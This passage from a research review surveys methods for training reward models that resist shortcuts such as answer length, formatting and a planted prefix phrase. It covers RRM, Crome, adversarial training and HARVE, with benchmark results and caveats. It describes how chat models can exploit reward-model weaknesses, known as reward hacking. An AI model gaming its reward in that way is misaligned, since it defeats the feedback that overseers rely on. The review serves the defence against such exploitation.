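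Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs, and the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60 per cent of them. They could make 14 new pairs from each original, but most would have been too easy, so they scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. By the paper's figures, about a third passed, which brought the total to 2.4 million pairs.

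On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model (RRM) scored 84.2 per cent and the ordinary one 80.6. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent on difficult chat questions and from 78.5 to 83.9 on safety, but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that length and format matter less in mathematics and programming, so there was less to correct.

When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the ordinary model's choices averaged 2,992 characters and RRM's averaged 1,770. A chat model trained with RRM's scores beat GPT-4 in 52.5 per cent of comparisons adjusted for length, compared with 33.5 per cent for one trained with the ordinary reward model. However, ODIN, a method aimed only at length, reached 48.3 per cent, so most of this gain may have come from fixing that one shortcut.

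To test another shortcut, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 per cent of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added it to randomly chosen answers in a best-of-N test. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

They argue that the new pairs remove the influence of such features, but a reward model could fit all the training data and keep the shortcut. It could pick the on-topic answer when there is only one, predict a tie when neither answer is on topic, and still pick the longer answer when both are. This rule fits every new pair, because each contains at least one off-topic answer. Networks learned similar combined rules in the number tasks. The shorter answers suggest that RRM did not simply learn this rule, but the training data do not rule it out.

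### Changing one quality at a time

Comparing two answers that are both on topic avoids this problem. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and clarity, and rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. For example, if an answer correctly dates the first Moon landing to 1969, the model might change the date to 1972 and keep the same length and layout. The reward model then learns to prefer the original. This is the same kind of counterfactual edit that crowdworkers made to film reviews, applied to preferences.

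A rewrite can still change length by accident, for instance when a clearer answer also becomes longer. The method, called Crome, therefore also presents the same two answers with an unrelated question, such as how to bake bread, and labels them a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. To minimize it, the model has to score the two answers equally when neither addresses the question, whatever their length or style.

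Srivastava and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with rewrites from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that compare two answers directly.

| Base model and category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
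| Gemma-2-9B, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, difficult chat | 52.9 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, average | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Crome had the highest average score with all three base models, mainly because of its safety and reasoning scores. But RRM did better than Crome on difficult chat questions with Qwen, and Crome scored slightly below ordinary training on easy chat questions with all three models.

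The gain did not depend entirely on a strong generator. With rewrites from the smaller Gemma-3-27B, Crome averaged 85.2 per cent, compared with 82.5 for RRM.

Dropping ties barely affected the chat models trained with RRM, but every version of Crome with ties beat the version without them on average. Ties may matter more for Crome because its rewrites can change length and style along with quality.

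### Number of examples and transfer

The main comparisons in both papers use one augmented set, so they do not show where extra pairs stop helping. Both methods discard pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with high confidence. This makes sense if such pairs have little effect on training, but it does not measure how many pairs are needed. Wei and colleagues' main results also start from a single pool of 100,000 examples, so none of these results match Min and colleagues' comparison of different numbers of swaps.

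On reasoning tasks, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) reports that its method clearly outperforms ordinary fine-tuning with only 100 to 200 training examples. This is the closest available figure, but the method is too different to indicate how many counterexamples would remove sycophancy or a preference for length.

Srivastava and colleagues provide better evidence on transfer by testing their reward models on reWordBench, which makes changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. They did not train Crome on these changes, but it was more accurate than the other reward models on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Some of this lead reflects Crome's higher accuracy in general. Its accuracy on the changed answers was 19.8 per cent lower than on RewardBench, only slightly less than RRM's drop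 of 21.5 per cent.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for a reward model's mistakes, adds them to the training data as examples, and reports that this makes the model harder to exploit. This kind of search can find shortcuts nobody has named, but only those it can reach.

*HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness, and still finds severe failures on some of the 13 kinds of weakness. Its remedy uses a small set of such pairs to find the directions in the model's internal representation that go with exploitative answers, then removes those directions from the final layer's weights without further training. The paper reports that this works better than fine-tuning and preserves the model's general ability. As with last-layer retraining in image networks, the model must already have learned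 the useful features. A stricter test of transfer would find the directions using some kinds of weakness and measure the effect on the others.
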